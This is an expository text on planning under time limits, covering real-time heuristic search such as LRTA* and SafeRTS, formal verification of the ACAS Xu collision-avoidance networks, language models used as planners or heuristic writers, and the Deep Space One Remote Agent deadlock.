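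Setting off early is safe here because both branches begin with the same corridor. If the fork came first and the robot couldn't turn back, it would have to guess. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) studies this tradeoff between gaining time and risking a wrong action, especially one the robot can't undo. It finds that deciding when to start acting is itself intractable in general, though some special cases take only polynomial time. Several simple methods that make the best-looking choice at each step did well on test cases derived from search problems.

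### Korf's real-time search

Real-time heuristic search lets a robot act without a complete plan. The planner chooses each action while the robot carries out the previous one, so it must decide before that action ends. Richard Korf introduced this kind of search in the 1980s. His best-known method is Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), which *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1988) describes as a variant of an earlier program, RTA*.

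LRTA* keeps a table with an estimate of each state's distance to the goal. In its simplest form, it repeats three steps:

1. For each neighbouring state, add the cost of moving there to that state's estimate.
2. Store the lowest of these totals as the new estimate for the current state.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest total.

The new estimates let the robot escape when the original ones mislead it. Suppose four rooms, W, X, Y and Z, lie in a row from left to right, and the goal is just behind the far wall of Z. The robot can reach the goal only through a tunnel that starts in W and takes the same time as four moves between rooms. The robot starts in Y. Its original estimates don't account for the wall, so they are 4 for W, 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z. When two totals are equal, the robot goes left.

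| Robot is in | Total to the left | Total to the right | New estimate | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Z |
| Z | 1 + 2 = 3 | Wall | 3 | Y |
| Y | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | X |
| X | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | W |
| W | 4 + 0 = 4 (tunnel) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 | Goal |

The robot makes four moves to reach the tunnel, when two would have been enough. If it went right whenever the totals were equal, it would need ten. Hernandez and Baier's *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* calls regions like this depressions, and notes that LRTA* easily becomes trapped in them because it may have to update the same estimates many times.

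Korf proves that RTA* always reaches the goal if there are finitely many states, every move has a positive cost, all estimates are finite, and the robot can reach the goal from every state. If the robot followed a loop forever, then each time it passed the state with the lowest estimate, it would have to raise that estimate, because the next state's estimate is at least as high and the move there has a positive cost. The estimates on the loop would therefore keep rising until a path off the loop had a lower estimated cost, and the robot would take it. Such a path exists because the robot can reach the goal from every state.

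The planner can look more than one move ahead by searching to a fixed depth and using its estimates of the states at that depth. Korf tested this form of RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles. On the 15-tile puzzle, looking 22 moves ahead meant examining about 2,600 positions per move, and the solutions averaged 106 moves, twice the optimum. On the 24-tile puzzle, whose optimal solutions nobody could practically compute, looking 25 moves ahead took tens of seconds to find solutions of about 400 moves, compared with an estimated optimum of 100. Korf reports that these were the first solutions any heuristic search had found for this puzzle.

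A player can undo every move in a sliding-tile puzzle, so these tests contained no dead ends.

### A gap in the completeness proof

Korf wrote that the same proof covers LRTA*. Thomas and Ruml (2026) show in *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that the proof doesn't always cover LRTA* if the planner looks more than one move ahead.

In their counterexample, a robot is in a row of six squares, *a* to *f*, and can reach the goal only by leaving the row at one of its ends. The estimates for the squares are 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5. From *d*, a planner that looks two moves ahead compares *b*, with a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and *f*, with 2 + 5 = 7. It stores 3 for *d*, which is the value *d* already had, and moves the robot to *c*, on the way to *b*. The situation in *c* is the mirror image, so the robot goes back to *d* and keeps moving between the two squares forever.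 The proof requires the value stored for the square the robot leaves to be higher than the value of the next square, but here both are 3.

None of the six estimates is too high. The problem is that they are inconsistent, meaning that the estimates for two squares can differ by more than the number of moves between them. Squares *b* and *c* are one move apart, but their estimates differ by two. With consistent estimates, LRTA* is complete at any depth.

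Thomas and Ruml fix the method by using the highest total along a path instead of the total at its end. The path from *d* through *c* to *b* has the totals 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the planner stores 4. The estimates now rise, and the robot eventually leaves.

The same fault has been found in two of three recent methods for planning among moving obstacles. In those methods, an estimate depends on the time. At a pedestrian crossing, the estimated time to cross might be 10 seconds if the robot can cross now and 45 if it has to wait for the light. Someone testing such a robot could easily miss the fault, because a robot that is slowly correcting its estimates also goes back and forth for a while.

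### What happens at dead ends

LRTA* assumes that the robot can reach the goal from every state, which is often false for a moving vehicle. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) tests a successor of LRTA* in two simulations where this assumption fails. In the first, a vehicle drives around a racetrack and can change its speed in each direction by at most one cell per step. The planner estimates the time to the goal as the distance divided by the top speed, so it prefers states close to the goal, where the vehicle is usually moving fast. In the second, a robot crosses a 50-by-50 grid among moving obstacles and is safe from them only in cells called bunkers.

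The vehicle crashed in many runs of both simulations, even when the planner could examine 1,000 states before each decision. The planner never checked whether the vehicle could still stop or turn after the last state it examined.

When the planner only favored safe states it happened to find, it crashed less often but still crashed. To avoid crashes reliably, a planner has to search for safe states deliberately.

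### Keeping a way out

The rule is to commit to an action only if the planner has verified a safe continuation, meaning a sequence of further actions that leads to a safe state. If the planner can't verify one for any new action before time runs out, the robot follows the continuation it already has. A robot that starts in a safe state then always has somewhere safe to go, provided that the domain model is right and the states listed as safe really are. (Some designers put the rule in a safety monitor outside the planner.)

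Someone has to supply the list of safe states. On the racetrack they are the states in which the vehicle stands still, and on the grid they are the bunkers. Cserna and colleagues' planner, SafeRTS, also uses an estimate of the distance to the nearest safe state. On the racetrack, that is the number of steps the vehicle needs to brake to a stop. The planner divides its time as follows:

1. Search towards the goal, examining ten states.
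2. Take the most promising state at the edge of this search, and look for a way from there to a safe state, examining at most ten more.
3. If there is one, record that the promising state has a safe continuation. If the search finds none, double both limits for the next round.
4. Repeat until time runs out. Then move towards the most promising state that lies beyond one with a safe continuation, but go no further than the last state that has one. If there is no such state, stay put if possible.

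The doubling keeps the planner from wasting much time on a state with no way out, while still letting it find a long way out if one is needed.

SafeRTS didn't crash in any of the tests, which covered 100 traffic grids and 75 starting positions on three tracks. On the traffic grids, it did almost as well as a complete search for the best route. That search would be useless there in practice, because the obstacles would have moved by the time it finished. Cserna and colleagues prove that one version of SafeRTS stays safe and always reaches the goal if the robot starts in a safe state, can remain in any safe state, and can reach the goal from all of them. Some of the traffic grids didn't meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't cover all of them, and the lack of crashes there is only evidence that the planner is safe.

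They also prove that no method can do this everywhere. Suppose a one-way road forks, with one branch leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. If the planner can't search far enough within its time limit to tell the branches apart, it has to guess. Only a robot that can wait at the fork can keep searching until it knows which branch leads to the goal.

### What a safe continuation costs

How far ahead a planner can search limits how fast a robot can safely go. A simpler planner in the same tests searched every sequence of up to ten actions for one that ended in a safe state. Cserna and colleagues note that this planner would never exceed a speed of nine, even on an empty straight, because a vehicle on the racetrack can lose at most one unit of speed per step in each direction.

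*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) measured how quickly the checks get harder. In its simulation, an aircraft moves forward as many cells per step as its altitude, so it flies faster at higher altitudes. The two lowest levels are safe, and above them each cell has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle. An aircraft that holds an altitude of ten has a 40% chance of hitting something in the next step if it doesn't plan.

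| Altitude and speed | States with a safe continuation | Average steps to a safe state | States examined to find the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 |

At high speed, each check takes longer and more checks fail. If the planner has time to examine only 40 states in total, it will usually fail to verify a continuation at a speed of 15, even when one exists.

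The planner can use its time better by finishing its search towards the goal before checking for safety. If a state at the edge of the search has a safe continuation, every state on the way there has one too, so checking the earlier states separately wastes effort. In one test, a version that spent 90% of its time on safety checks and searched for the goal slightly more greedily doubled the performance of the basic design. More checking let the aircraft fly higher, and therefore faster.

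The new design did less well on a racetrack. It moved the vehicle faster, but the older SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short or moderate. Cserna and colleagues conclude that the track is unsuitable for such tests because a single early choice can have a very large effect. That may be right, but some wrong turns on real roads also have serious consequences. Even a planner that could recognize every dead end became 50 times slower on this track as the time per action increased, apparently because it kept revisiting the same states.

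With this rule, the planner can lose completeness as well as speed. If the nearest bunker on the way to the goal is 12 steps away and the planner can check only 10, the robot may stay in its current bunker forever, even though a safe route exists.

### When stopping is not safe

These guarantees depend on having somewhere safe to wait. A slow robot in an empty corridor can wait safely almost anywhere, so it can stop whenever its planner runs out of time. A vehicle at speed can't stop immediately, and some places are dangerous to stop in.

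Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if every sequence of actions from it ends in a collision. The vehicle that is 14 metres from an obstacle and needs 18.75 metres to stop is in such a state if the obstacle blocks the whole road. It hasn't hit anything yet, so a planner that only checks each state for collisions will accept the state.

To recognize all such states, a planner would have to consider every manoeuvre the vehicle could make and how everything around it will move. Testing a few prepared manoeuvres, such as braking hard in a straight line or braking while steering left or right, takes less computation. If one of them brings the vehicle safely to a place where it can stay, a collision isn't inevitable. If they all fail, the planner avoids the state, even though a more complicated manoeuvre might have worked. It may therefore miss some routes, but it never accepts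 a state that is certain to end in a crash.

The manoeuvre also has to end somewhere safe. A car that stops on a level crossing to avoid hitting the car in front can still be hit by a train. Before the car drives onto the rails, its planner has to verify that there is room for it on the other side.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its safe continuation has to be a path it can keep flying, such as a circle. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 440 metres. The planner therefore needs an obstacle-free space almost 900 metres wide, and it can't send the aeroplane into a narrower valley unless it has verified the way out at the other end. Circling is safe only while the aeroplane has more fuel than it needs to land.

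A robot in a crowd can usually stop safely, but it may then never start again. Suppose its planner assumes that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within three metres, so one who starts in the middle of a corridor four metres wide could block it. With several people around, the planner finds no path that is certain to be free, and the robot stands still. This is known as the freezing robot problem. A faster computer doesn't solve it, because no safe path exists under the planner's assumptions.

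The model leaves out that people make room for one another and usually for a robot too. If the designer adds this, the planner can find a way through, but the plan is correct only if people step aside. The robot still has a safe continuation if, as in an unfamiliar building, it drives slowly enough to stop within the free space ahead. It can then move into a gap as it opens and stop before touching anyone if the gap closes.

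## What guarantees remain when the planner is a neural network or a language model?

A search can overrun its deadline because nobody knows beforehand how many states it will have to examine. A neural network that maps a situation straight to an action instead runs the sensor readings through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so easy and hard situations take the same time, and engineers can measure that time before the robot first moves.

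But unlike Hanks and Weld's loop, a network doesn't test its answer or keep alternatives, so it comes with no proof of soundness or completeness. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, but this doesn't guarantee good outputs for other inputs. In the parcel problem, a network might learn to head home after every delivery, even when the battery is empty. It might also send the robot back and forth between B and C forever, charging each time.

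Under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, no networks whose size grows only polynomially with the problem could answer every STRIPS problem correctly. A program could still check a network on one small problem, such as the parcel robot's, by looking at its answer in each of the 18 states the robot can reach. An aircraft's sensor readings vary continuously, so no program could check them all one by one.

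### Squeezing a table into a network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each second it gives one of five answers: turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft needn't turn. Its designers did the planning in advance, using an optimization method called dynamic programming to score all five answers in a very large number of situations, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the answer with the best score.

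Seven numbers describe each situation, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. The table covers 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers shrank it by a factor of 180 (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). It would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on older aircraft computers, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

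Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, and its answer differs from the table's in 2% of the situations the table covers. Decision trees, the best alternative they found, differed in more than 6% even at 100 megabytes.

The usual way of training penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low. But the two best scores are often nearly equal, so a tiny error can change which answer ranks first. The network was therefore trained with heavier penalties for the errors that could do this, which are scores too low for the best answer or too high for the others. This raised the share of turn advice that the network reproduced from about 73% to more than 90%.

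The single network took 50 times as long as the table, which is too slow for an old computer that may have to deal with 30 other aircraft within a second. It was replaced by 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Only one network has to run for a given situation, so the answer comes slightly faster than from the table.

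In ten million simulated encounters, there were 147 near mid-air collisions per million with the table and 185 with the small networks. Part of the increase came from a sudden jump in the table's scores. These networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate a jump, and doing so distorted their scores elsewhere. After the team removed the jump from the training data and made another correction, the networks' rate fell to 145. The difference from the table's 147 may be due to chance, and the networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

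Ten million encounters are still only a sample. Julian and colleagues write that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for all inputs in a given range.

### Proving a property for infinitely many inputs

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is thus either on or off. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, whose largest and smallest values are easy to find.

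An engineer might want to prove that a small network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input *x* between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Each unit is at most 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. But the second unit outputs 0 when *x* is zero or positive, and the first outputs 0 when *x* is negative. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, so checking these two cases proves the limit for all of the infinitely many inputs.

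With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the cases. It starts from the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a unit that it has had to repair five times. After each split it recalculates the bounds on the other units' inputs. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

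They applied Reluplex to 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, with 300 units each.

| Property | Proved | Violated | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst answer | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
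| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other tests of consistent advice | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 41 proofs in the top row took 110 hours in total. They cover every input in the stated range, whereas any number of simulations would cover only some of them.

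Not all of the 35 violations needed repair. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was too strict. The violation after "weak left" was a real error, because the network's output for that input differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network. The value of a proof therefore depends on whether someone has specified the right property, much as the value of a planner's soundness depends on whether the domain model is correct.

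### How reliable are the verifiers?

A verifier can also be unsound. Reluplex rounds its numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The rules allow at most six hours for such a set. The Reluplex runs that gave an answer took about ten days, though on different hardware and a slightly different set of problems.

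Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The contest included 60 problems in which the verifier had to prove that no slight change to a picture alters an image classifier's answer. The best program solved 38, though the organizers had chosen many of the problems for their difficulty.

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one result that the judges counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The overall winner had one such result, and a new, unfinished program had 955. This happened even though an incorrect result loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns.

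A false claim to have proved that a network satisfies a property is harder to catch than a false claim that it violates one, because anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it. The organizers know the answers to one set of problems in advance, and Ladner and colleagues name requiring verifiers to produce their proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Good advice every second, and still a collision

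Every property in the table above concerns a single answer, but an aircraft follows a sequence of answers. A network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second while another aircraft is directly ahead. It would satisfy the two properties about that situation because it never outputs "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the other one.

To rule this out, a verifier has to include the aircraft's motion. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this by grouping similar states of an encounter and working backwards from collisions to find the states that could have led to them. If these include a possible starting state, either the networks are unsafe or the groups are too coarse, so the method makes the groups finer until it finds an encounter that ends in a collision without any grouping.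 It found such encounters for the early prototype, even though the prototype's individual outputs had passed many tests.

Other systems have done better. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports verifying two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. For a related network that advises aircraft to climb or descend, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that researchers have proved correctness in some special cases and disproved it in others. The original proposal for ACAS X was itself unsafe, according to the same paper, so a network that copied it perfectly would have had the same faults.

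### Asking a language model for a plan

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A user can give it a domain model, a starting state and a goal, and ask for a plan. Nothing in the language model tests the plan before the user sees it. DeepSeek-R1, which researchers have tested as a planner, has 671 billion parameters, about 60 million times as many as one of the small ACAS Xu networks. The best verifiers already fail on image classifiers that are far smaller.

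A language model's running time is also less predictable than that of the ACAS Xu networks. Recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers limit its length. A model that hits the limit may stop before it produces a plan.

Many people have tried to improve on querying the model once by building a search around it. Their program might ask the model to suggest promising actions in each state and then judge the results. *Thought of Search*, a 2024 paper by Michael Katz and colleagues, argues that these methods give up soundness and completeness without gaining efficiency. In the parcel problem, for example, the model might never suggest charging, or it might accept a move out of C with an empty battery.

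Designers normally give up a guarantee to save time, but each query to a language model takes far longer than the search step it replaces. At one second per state, a search through 10,000 states takes nearly three hours. An ordinary program can generate and check that many simple states in well under a second.

In the same year, a position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning in "LLM-Modulo frameworks", which pair the model with external verifiers. The model suggests a plan, a verifier checks it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. If the verifier is sound and the program returns only plans that pass, the system is sound. It isn't complete, because the model may never suggest a correct plan even when one exists, so repeated failures don't show that the problem has no solution.

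### Frontier models against classical planners

The first half of that title is now out of date. Language models still failed on simple planning problems in 2023, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the best model they tested solved more problems than the winners of the latest planning competition. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the later one adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

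The evaluation used eight domains from the 2023 competition, with 45 new problems generated in each so that no model could have seen the solutions during training. Some problems involved restacking up to 477 blocks or required plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in a standard test set from 2023. Each model received the problem in PDDL, the usual language for domain models, with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The validator VAL checked the plans.

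The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings so that the model could no longer get hints from words like "drive" or "truck", a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Program | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a common baseline | 204 | 204 |
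| DecStar, a 2023 winner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what models can do now.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from two domains. In one, the planner has to make sandwiches for children with allergies. In the other, called Spanner, a man walks down a one-way path to a workshop and must pick up enough spanners on the way, because each one can tighten only a single nut. The model solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in these two domains and 25 fewer in the other six. It failed on nine of the 45 problems in an elevator domain where each of the three classical planners solved all 45. Running all three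 classical planners on each problem would have solved at least 253, more than any of the models did.

Spanner is hard for planners that rely on the delete relaxation, which assumes that actions never make facts false. Under this assumption a used spanner stays usable, so one seems enough for all the nuts, and nothing leads the planner to pick up a second before it is too late to go back. A person would see at once that the man should take every spanner he passes. Some of the models' reasoning also shows general strategies like this. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often begins by putting every block on the table, the simple method that makes a version of that domain easy in theory.

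The random names help test whether the models merely remember familiar problems. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. In the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than with normal names, which is good evidence that it can work from the rules alone.

The models are not sound, despite their high scores. For 115 of the 360 problems with normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer contained no valid plan, and without a validator a user couldn't reliably tell valid plans from invalid ones. The scores in the table are therefore for a model combined with a validator, as in Kambhampati's proposal, but with only one attempt.

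The argument about efficiency still mostly holds. Corrêa and colleagues note that the classical planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. But the extra computation now has some benefit, because in domains like Spanner the models find plans that the strongest classical planners didn't find in half an hour.

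### Letting the model write the heuristic

Using the language model once per domain instead of once per problem takes less computation. The model writes a heuristic as a short program that takes a state and estimates the distance to the goal. An ordinary planner then uses this program on every problem in the domain. The planner still computes what each action does and checks whether the goal holds, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make the planner return a wrong plan.

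An earlier method had a language model write 25 heuristics for each domain and kept the one that solved the most training problems. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, argue that a count of solved problems doesn't show the model why a program failed. They test each program for a precise property and, if a program lacks it, give the model a counterexample.

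They wanted a heuristic good enough for simple hill climbing, which moves to any neighbouring state with a lower estimate and gives up if there is none. Unlike FF's version, it never looks more than one action ahead. The heuristic, whose estimate in state *s* is *h*(*s*), is "direct" if two conditions hold for every non-goal state *s* that can be reached from the start by actions that each lower the estimate. The state must have a neighbour *s*′ with *h*(*s*′) < *h*(*s*), and no such neighbour may be a dead end. Hill climbing then always reaches the goal. The estimate falls with every action, so the search can't return to an earlier state, and with finitely many states it must eventually stop, which it can do only at a goal state.

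FF's estimate fails this test in the parcel problem. Once the robot has picked up the parcel, no single action lowers the estimate, so hill climbing gets stuck.

The procedure works as follows:

1. The model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes a heuristic for the domain.
2. A checking program takes the training problems in turn and follows every chain of actions that lowers the estimate.
3. If it finds a state with no better neighbour, it stops and reports that state, its estimate and the estimates of all its neighbours. It also reports dead ends.
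4. The model receives this report, along with all its earlier programs and their failures, and writes a new heuristic. The loop ends when a heuristic passes on all the training problems or after ten repairs.

One repair concerned two stacks of two blocks whose top blocks had to change places. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block and added a penalty of two when the robot was holding a block whose destination was still covered. Picking up either block therefore raised the estimate from four to five, and hill climbing got stuck at the start. The final heuristic detects beforehand that the two blocks are in each other's way and adds the penalty at once, so the estimate starts at six and falls to five when the robot picks up a block.

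Pereira and colleagues ran the procedure three times on each of ten domains. On average it needed 3.4 programs, compared with the fixed 25 of the earlier method, and about 11 minutes of checking per domain instead of 206 hours of processor time. They then compared the heuristics with FF's estimate and the earlier method on 900 problems, most much larger than the training problems, allowing five minutes for each. To see whether the counterexamples mattered, they also ran a version of the loop that gave the model only the problem its heuristic had failed to solve and the number of states searched.

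| Heuristic | Solved with best-first search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF's estimate | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 programs | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired without counterexamples | 573 | 412 |
| Repaired with counterexamples | not reported | 623 |

Best-first search, like FF's second search, can return to states it passed over earlier. Heuristics repaired with counterexamples did better without best-first search than the other heuristics did with it, although the best of 25 programs solved more problems in four of the ten domains. FF's estimate ran in the same simple planner as the others, so its low score is weak evidence of how the competition winners would have done.

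The evidence that the heuristics are direct on new problems is weaker than it looks. Only one of the 2,700 test runs got stuck, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are effectively direct on virtually all the test problems. But about 830 runs timed out, and some might have got stuck later. Each run also follows a single path, while directness must hold on every path on which the estimate falls. Even on the training problems, the checking program counts a heuristic as direct if it finds no violation within 30 seconds. These limitations don't affect whether the plans are correct, but they mean that hill climbing with these heuristics isn't guaranteed to find one.

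In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write planning programs. They found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary. Programs that chose each action directly were faster on simple problems, while programs that guided a search solved more of the complex ones.

### Which part may the model write?

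The guarantees depend on which part of the planner the language model writes.

| What the model writes | Can a mistake lead to a wrong plan? | Can a mistake hide a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that only set the order of a complete search | No | No |
| Estimates for hill climbing | No | Yes |
| Rules for choosing the next action, if the planner checks each action and the goal | No | Yes |
| The code that works out what each action does | Yes | Yes |
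| The code that tests for the goal | Yes | Yes |

Even in the top row, the planner can miss a plan if it discards states that the heuristic wrongly labels as dead ends. The model's program must also be unable to change anything in the planner. If a heuristic accidentally alters the state it is evaluating, the planner could treat the battery as full when it isn't.

The model can also write the last two parts, so that nobody has to write a domain model. A user could describe the parcel robot in plain English and have a complete search running a minute later. But mistakes in the model's code do the same harm as mistakes in a hand-written domain model. Code that ignores the battery leads to the six-action plan again, and code that leaves out charging leads to a false report that no plan exists. If the goal test checks only that the parcel is in C, the search returns a four-action plan that doesn't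 bring the robot home.

If a separate domain model exists, a validator can use it to catch the two wrong plans, but not the false report that no plan exists. Without a separate domain model, the language model's code is the only formal description of the world, and the plans are correct according to that code. Someone who knows the robot then has to read the code or test it on cases with known answers, such as a move with an empty battery.

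## What harm follows when a planner is wrong, stuck or late?

A wrong plan causes harm only when a machine carries it out, and the harm depends on where the machine is and who is near it. Dependability research distinguishes reliability from safety. Lussier and colleagues define reliability as delivering correct service continuously over a period of time, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock is safe by this definition but unreliable, because it makes no deliveries.

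Suppose a drone carries medicine between two hospitals. An unsound planner may fly it into a power line, and the drone may fall on someone. An incomplete planner may report that there is no route when one exists, so the medicine isn't delivered. A late planner delays the delivery if the drone hasn't taken off, but in flight the drone may hit a crane before the planner returns a route around it.

On this first guess, unsoundness threatens safety, incompleteness threatens reliability, and lateness threatens both.

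### Where the simple match fails

Many unsound plans only make the system less reliable. The six-action plan in the parcel problem, for example, leaves the robot standing in C with an empty battery, which is a nuisance. The harm depends on what the planner ignored. An action usually just fails if the planner ignored one of its requirements, such as battery charge. But if the planner ignored one of the action's effects, such as knocking over a person on the way, the robot completes the action and causes that harm.

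An incomplete planner can also cause deaths. Suppose the drone has two minutes of battery left, and the only clear place to land is a roof behind a mast. If the planner saves time by leaving out all approaches near masts, it finds nowhere to land, and the drone comes down wherever the battery runs out. Even when the drone is still on the ground, a false report that no route exists can endanger a patient who needs the medicine within the hour.

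The situation a planning failure leaves the machine in is therefore a better guide to the harm than the type of failure. A missing or late plan delays a machine that can wait, but when the machine can't wait, and even stopping as a last resort may be dangerous, a missing plan can be as bad as a wrong one.

A mistake can also stay in a planner for a long time without having any effect. Lussier and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, an error is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a failure is a deviation from the service the system should provide. For the parcel robot, the fault is that the planner ignores the battery, the error is the six-action plan in its memory, and the failure is that the robot gets stranded in C. If all the parcels go to B, the round trip takes exactly the two units that the battery holds,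 so every plan works and the fault stays dormant until somebody sends a parcel to C.

### The engine that Deep Space One didn't switch off

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control its Deep Space One probe. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned goals such as "thrust for at most 12 hours" into a schedule of tasks. An executive carried out the schedule and sent commands to the spacecraft. A third part compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults.

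The Remote Agent experiment began on 17 May at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. At about 7:00 the next morning, the team noticed that the program had not commanded the ion engine to stop when it should have. The program had stopped carrying out its plan but was otherwise running normally.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, trace the problem to the executive's code. Two of its tasks ran at the same time and signalled to each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty loop, in which one task did roughly the following:

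1. Check a counter to see whether the other task has sent a new signal.
2. If it hasn't, go to sleep until the next signal comes.
3. Note the counter's new value, send a signal to the other task, and go back to step 1.

If the other task sent its signal between steps 1 and 2, the first task missed the signal and went to sleep. The other task was waiting for an answer, so both waited forever. The programmers could have prevented this by making steps 1 and 2 a single step that nothing can interrupt.

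The cause therefore lay in execution. The planner had worked correctly, and checking the plan against the domain model would have found no error. This case is not evidence about soundness, completeness or tractability, even though the program that failed was the best-known planning system of its time.

The failure delayed part of the experiment but never appeared to endanger the spacecraft. The team stopped the experiment after achieving about 70% of its objectives, wrote a six-hour scenario for the rest, and completed it that Friday. Ground controllers could have shut off the Remote Agent at any time with one command.

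They also had a repair ready before the second run, but the mission decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the same timing was unlikely to recur within six hours. The Remote Agent team had made similar decisions before the flight. Of 66 proposed changes to its software, a review board rejected 18, including six of the last ten, because every repair could introduce a new fault and there was less and less time for testing. Where it could, the team kept the known bug and changed the scenario so that the bug wouldn't matter.

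### What 300 quiet hours can prove

The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground, but in flight it appeared in less than a day.

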